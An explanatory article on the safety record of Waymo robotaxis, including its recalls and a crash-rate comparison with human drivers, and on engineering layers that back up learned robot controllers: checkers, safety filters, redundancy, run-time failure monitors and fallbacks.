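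Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of the crashes. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports the same sequence of events in Dallas.

A count of the deaths Waymo's cars caused should be compared with the deaths the average driver causes, because the overall human rate includes every death, whoever was at fault. Waymo's supporters could argue that its cars have caused none, which would let the failure-free test apply. If the average driver caused deaths at half the overall rate, that test would need 550 million miles.

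Counting every fatal crash, Waymo's cars had been involved in two by the end of June 2026, or 0.7 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be less than a tenth of the US rate for human drivers, which is 1.09, or more than twice as high. With the third crash included, showing that Waymo's rate is below 1.09 would take about 710 million miles in total. Waymo (2026) put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, so it would reach that total around the middle of 2028 if there were no further fatal crashes. The comparison is rough because the US rate counts people killed on all kinds of road, while Waymo's counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

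The record on serious injuries is good, but there is hardly any separate evidence about deaths, because two of the three serious-injury crashes were presumably the fatal ones from 2025. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the other vehicles.

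### One fault in every car

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks, though no car hit anyone. It had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after the update. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had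 received no citations since March 2026.

Construction zones on freeways caused a similar problem. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving the next day, updated its software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

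Even after the repair, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California banned the company from freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too. It issued one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over police hand signals, which together covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 20 November it was still working on the repair for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

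None of this shows in the injury rate. The freeway incidents injured nobody, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. School buses are a small part of city driving. At 3 million miles a week, Waymo would have about 14 injury crashes in the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations. If each illegal pass had a 1% chance of injuring a child, the 12 passes would raise the expected number only to 14.1.

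An average over many years could hide a much worse fault. Suppose an update made the fleet cause ten times as many serious crashes as human drivers, and Waymo took a week to withdraw it. In that week the cars would drive 4 million miles and have about eight serious crashes, more than in their whole history so far. The total would still be only 11 in 275 million miles, about 80% below the human benchmark. The usual confidence intervals don't cover this risk either, because they assume that crashes happen independently, but a shared fault can affect many cars at once, as when seven entered closed lanes on the same day.

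### Koopman's objections

The safety engineer Philip Koopman warned that companies could choose flattering benchmarks. Waymo partly addresses this concern by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same counties and on the same types of road, and by publishing the data needed to repeat the calculation. But the result holds only for those conditions. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, and Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, limits his favourable view of their safety to the places where they are allowed to operate today.

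Koopman also argued that any software update could invalidate the miles driven before it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, as researchers have done with automatic emergency braking, and says that separating them by version would weaken the statistics. The school-bus fault supports Koopman's argument, because an update introduced it into a fleet with an excellent record.

Waymo's fleet is now large enough to test whether a new software version has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 14 million miles without such a crash, which the fleet drives in less than four weeks. A version as safe as Waymo's average so far would have about an 85% chance of passing. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

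Waymo's stated position on the decision to expand is close to Koopman's. It says it approves each release through a safety case and uses crash rates only afterwards, to check that the process works. The approval process evidently missed the school-bus fault and, twice, the problem with construction zones. The cars' behaviour on public roads revealed both problems.

### What other companies publish

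No such analysis is possible for Waymo's main competitors. Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had reported 18 crashes in California in 2026 by early October, but it is impossible to tell whether that is a good record without knowing its mileage.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none in the following months, and it redacts most of the important details. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 4% chance of driving a million miles there without an injury crash, and a 72% chance of driving 100,000 miles without one.

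The large Chinese operators, such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, regularly announce their fleet sizes and ride counts, but neither number measures crashes per mile. Waymo's results are therefore evidence that a driverless taxi can be much safer than the average driver, but not that driverless taxis in general are much safer.

### How much of the driving is learned?

Waymo's cars use neural networks to recognise objects and predict how other road users will move. Unlike Tesla's cars, they also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Some of their behaviour appears to follow priorities set by engineers. For instance, Waymo fixed the school-bus fault by stopping the car from putting "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped while the lights flash".

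Remote assistants can also give a Waymo information or suggest what to do when it sends a question about something it can't interpret, but this help can fail. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question about whether the bus's signals were active. An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

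Waymo can respond to a fault before it has a software fix by updating its maps and restricting where its cars drive. In spring 2026, it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While engineers worked on the software, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. Suspending freeway service similarly kept its cars out of freeway construction zones.

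These limits also cause problems at the boundary of a car's permitted area. In March 2026, roadworks in Miami led a Waymo to that boundary, where it braked hard and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes until a truck towed it away.

Waymo's crash rates don't show how much of its safety comes from the trained network, how much from remote staff, and how much from limits on where and in what weather the cars drive. A company with an equally good network but no remote staff or driving limits could not expect the same record.

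## Can other safety layers carry part of the target?

A reliability target applies to the whole machine, so a learned controller doesn't have to meet it alone. In a common arrangement, the learned controller proposes a movement and a simpler checker approves or rejects it. After a rejection, a fallback takes over and brings the robot to a safe state. Salako and Muhammad describe this design for driverless cars. The rate of dangerous failures is then roughly

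dangerous proposals per hour × share the checker misses + dangerous failures of the fallback per hour

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, and the fallback always works. The learned controller may then make one dangerous proposal every 10,000 hours. Showing that takes 30,000 failure-free hours instead of 30 million. The checker must also be tested on about 3,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. Testers can stage these, but the staged proposals have to resemble the mistakes this controller makes.

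The checker also has to act early enough. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes an older design called Simplex, in which a complex controller runs alongside a simple, carefully verified one. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe, and the simple controller takes over at the limit of those states. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of a tenth of a second, it must take over about 20 metres from an obstacle. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

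### Checkers in use

A factory can monitor speed and distance with a laser scanner. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm about 25, so the system must start reacting when they are 89 centimetres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. The calculation doesn't depend on which task the neural network was performing. However, the arm also stops for people who would have walked past, and stopping doesn't help if it has already dropped something heavy.

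Force limits allow people and robots to touch, which some jobs require. They work best for blunt, padded arms, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a deep cut if the gripper is holding a knife.

A safety filter corrects a movement instead of rejecting it. Let h be the distance between the robot and an obstacle. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

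With α = 2 per second, a hand 20 centimetres from a glass may approach it at up to 40 centimetres per second, and a hand 2 centimetres away at up to 4 centimetres per second. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so in theory the hand never reaches the glass. The filter calculates, many times a second, the permitted command closest to the learned controller's own.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to hundreds of points on a robot arm and on any object it held. They replaced plain distance with a smoother function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. In simulations with obstacles in the way, they compared their filter with an earlier one that protects only the robot's hand.

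| Share of attempts | No filter | Hand only | Whole arm and held object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

The whole-arm filter cut the collision rate from 76.9% to 8.8%, almost the tenfold reduction that adds one nine of reliability. Leaving the held object out of the filter lowered the share of collision-free attempts to 76.7%. The filter also reduced success in one group of tasks from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the controller kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

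The filter has a mathematical guarantee against collisions, but about one attempt in eleven still ended in a collision. The guarantee assumes that the sensors never underestimate the space obstacles occupy, and it doesn't cover an obstacle no sensor has observed or a held object that slips in the gripper. Some of the remaining collisions came from the simulator's simplified shapes. On their real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used a neural network to find the object to be picked up, then erased that area from the obstacle map because the gripper has to touch the object. A person's fingers inside that area could be erased too.

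*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a related filter on a small real arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from 4% to 46%. If no safe command exists, the filter lets the learned controller's original command through, so it offers no protection when a fallback is most needed.

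For cars, Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety turns driving rules into formulas. The minimum gap to the car in front is

gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. The car may accelerate at up to a while responding and then brakes at b or harder, and the car in front brakes at no more than B. Take two cars at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be at least 58 metres. If the car can count on braking at 6 instead of 4, 30 metres is enough, so the guarantee depends on assumptions about tyres and road surfaces. The rules also do nothing about a car that the sensors have missed. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) therefore pairs them with separate checks on the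 sensors and on the plausibility of what the perception software reports.

### Why a good checker is rarely simple

Jackson and colleagues argue that a checker for a driverless car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, but that these properties are hard to combine. For example, a simple checker might brake when a set share of its laser readings come from something close. If that share is 10%, falling snow can stop the car on an empty road, but if it is 90%, the car can hit a motorcycle. Distinguishing snowflakes from motorcycles takes more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

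They require the main software to prove to the checker that the path is clear. The software selects laser readings that show this and sends them to the checker. The sensor digitally signs the readings so that the software can't alter them undetected. The checker only has to confirm that the readings are genuine and dense enough to leave no room for an obstacle. This means that the neural networks don't have to be trusted, although the sensors and brakes still do. The checker also needs assumptions about how people move, because someone could step into a clear path a second later.

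### Two channels and a product

Redundancy promises a large saving in testing. Suppose a robot has two channels, either of which can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million hours. Testers could check each channel in about 30,000 failure-free hours, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes this argument for building one channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar. The company says that each needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensors early.

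The product also assumes that somebody notices a failed channel within the hour. If the checker can fail silently and technicians test it once a month, each failure lasts 360 hours on average. The checker is then not working 3.6% of the time, and the joint failure rate rises 360-fold, to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats both channels at once, are harder to remove. If β is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other, then

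joint failure rate ≈ β × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸

With β = 1%, the channels fail together about once in a million hours. Nearly all of these joint failures have a common cause, so making the channels' separate failures rarer would hardly help.

To get back to about 10⁻⁸, β would have to be no more than one in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 300 million hours, as long as it would take to test the pair directly. Engineers could speed this up by staging failures, but only for causes they have thought of.

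### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

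Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

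Knight and Leveson's counts give an average of 13 joint failures per million tests across all possible pairs, compared with about 700 for a single program. Adding a second program still cut the failure rate by a factor of 54, though the factor would have been almost 2,000 if the programs had failed independently. About 2% of failures were shared, close to the 1% in the example above. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs, and theirs had at most about 1,000 lines.

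Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could show independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. In 100 years of testing, there is a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate that a majority-vote system fails at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Practical experiments can therefore reveal dependence between versions, but they can't establish enough independence for such a target.

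N-version programming has become popular again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Easily made versions of a learned controller probably don't differ much, because if two networks are trained on the same recordings, neither will have seen the situations missing from them.

### Different sensors and simpler tasks

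Knight and Leveson's programs all received the same data and did the same job, but a robot's safety layers don't have to. A camera and a radar measure different things, and a checker can have an easier task than the controller. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a bush, a lidar checker can still stop the car, since it only has to detect something solid. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't show how many remain.

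Channels can also fail together without sharing any fault. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but only in heavy snow, which falls 1% of the time. In snow, each then fails once in 100 hours. Even if they fail independently during snow, both fail in one snowy hour out of 10,000, or one hour in a million overall. That is 100 times the rate you get by multiplying their average failure rates. In this example, keeping the car off the road in snow would improve safety more than adding a third channel.

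*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) makes avoiding common causes of failure a design principle. It notes that General Motors and Waymo both reported using separate collision-avoidance systems but gave little detail on how their cars resolve disagreements between duplicate channels. A fault in a shared power supply or map, or a wrong requirement, can affect both channels even if their sensors differ. To support Mobileye's figure of tens of thousands of hours, a developer would need to know how often the camera channel and the radar and lidar channel miss the same object, which separate tests of each channel can't measure.

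### Catching failures as they happen

A checker based on distance or force can't detect that a robot is about to drop a plate. Run-time monitors check for signs that the learned controller is failing. Sentinel, a monitor described by Agia, combines two methods. The first compares successive plans, which overlap because the controller plans several movements, carries out a few and plans again. If one plan goes left of an obstacle and the next goes right, something is probably wrong. Sentinel adds up such disagreements during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

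A robot can also fail while its planned actions remain consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel sends video of the robot to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress on its task. An answer took 14 seconds on average in Agia's tests, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision.

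Both methods were needed in simulation. The consistency check alone caught 44% of calm failures, and the two methods together caught 93%. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested another approach on real robots, using signals from inside the controller's network.

| Monitor and real-robot task | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check, pushing a chair | 8 of 10 | 1 in 10 successful runs |
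| Sentinel's video check, pushing a chair | 9 of 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Internal signals, stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 |
| Internal signals, handling cups | 8 of 14 | 1 in total |

Sentinel's two checks together caught all ten failures, though three were caught by only one check. Ten failures are weak evidence that the checks miss different things, and the combination could still miss up to 26% of failures at 95% confidence. The cup monitor caught all six failures that involved the second cup but none of the four that involved the first, because those four runs ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

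A monitor that catches 80% of failures adds about 0.7 of a nine to reliability if every alarm comes in time, because a fifth of the failures remain. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't predict them. Sentinel's false alarm rate has a statistical limit, but only for runs like those used to set its threshold, and there is no guarantee that it will catch failures.

### What false stops cost

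At 300 cycles an hour, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 7% of successful cycles stops a picking robot needlessly about 21 times an hour. If the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, that is 70 needless stops for every real failure.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when such stops are worthwhile. In simulation, they saved the robot's state at regular points during each attempt and replayed it from there to see whether the attempt could still succeed. They counted one reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a unit. The highest false-alarm rate that still saves money is

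[p / (1 − p)] × share of failures caught × saving per catch ÷ cost of a needless stop

where p is the robot's failure rate. One controller failed in 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that watched for lack of movement caught 88% of these failures and saved about 0.09 resets each time, while a needless stop cost 1.24. It could therefore afford false alarms in about 1% of successful attempts, but it raised them in 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that recognised each failure at the start could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the controller and on when the false alarms came.

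Many alarms also came too late. This monitor typically raised its alarm at step 133 of 220. If the controller carried on, only 14 of its 66 failed attempts had a point from which success was still likely, and that point typically passed by step 44. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm let go and backed away, 34 of them had such a point. Using this recovery instead of a full reset cut the extra cost of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening for the two stronger controllers, though one saved money for a weaker controller that failed 34% of the time.

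The formula allows fewer false alarms as robots improve. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even a detector that catches every failure could raise a false alarm in only about one successful attempt in 5,000. However, all the failures in this study were attempts that ran out of time, so catching one saved little. If a needless stop costs $1 and an injury costs $1 million, a checker is worth having even if it causes hundreds of thousands of needless stops for each injury it prevents, provided that stopping is harmless.

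### Where stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually safe for a train or an arm bolted to the floor. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and a disagreement turned the lights red. An aircraft in flight does not have this option. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and a disagreement disconnected the system. This was acceptable only because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a proposal for naval aircraft in which a monitor switches to simple, predictable guidance if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted space.

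Other robots have the same problem. A walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut, so it has to sit down first. If a surgical robot freezes while clamping an artery, the patient depends on it until a surgeon takes over, and letting go could be worse. Jackson and colleagues consider emergency braking for no reason on a fast road clearly unacceptable. They also see a problem in handing control to a human driver, since people who only watch tend to lose concentration.

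Two channels that disagree can show that something is wrong, but not which is right. If the machine can't stop, it needs a third channel or a good reason to trust one of the two. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a car that excludes inconsistent perception networks from a vote and has a separate fallback perception path.

The fallback then has to work until the machine reaches a safe state. The next table assumes that the main controller hands over once in 100 hours and that the fallback fails once in 10,000 hours of use. The times are illustrative.

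| Machine | Time to reach safety | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sitting down | 5 seconds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Car leaving a motorway | 2 minutes | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Surgical robot, until a surgeon takes over | 10 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Airliner over an ocean | 3 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The same fallback could be reliable enough for a car and thousands of times too unreliable for an airliner. Even the short times are optimistic, because the fallback has to work in the conditions that made the main controller fail, as when a humanoid slips on oil and has to sit down on the oily floor.
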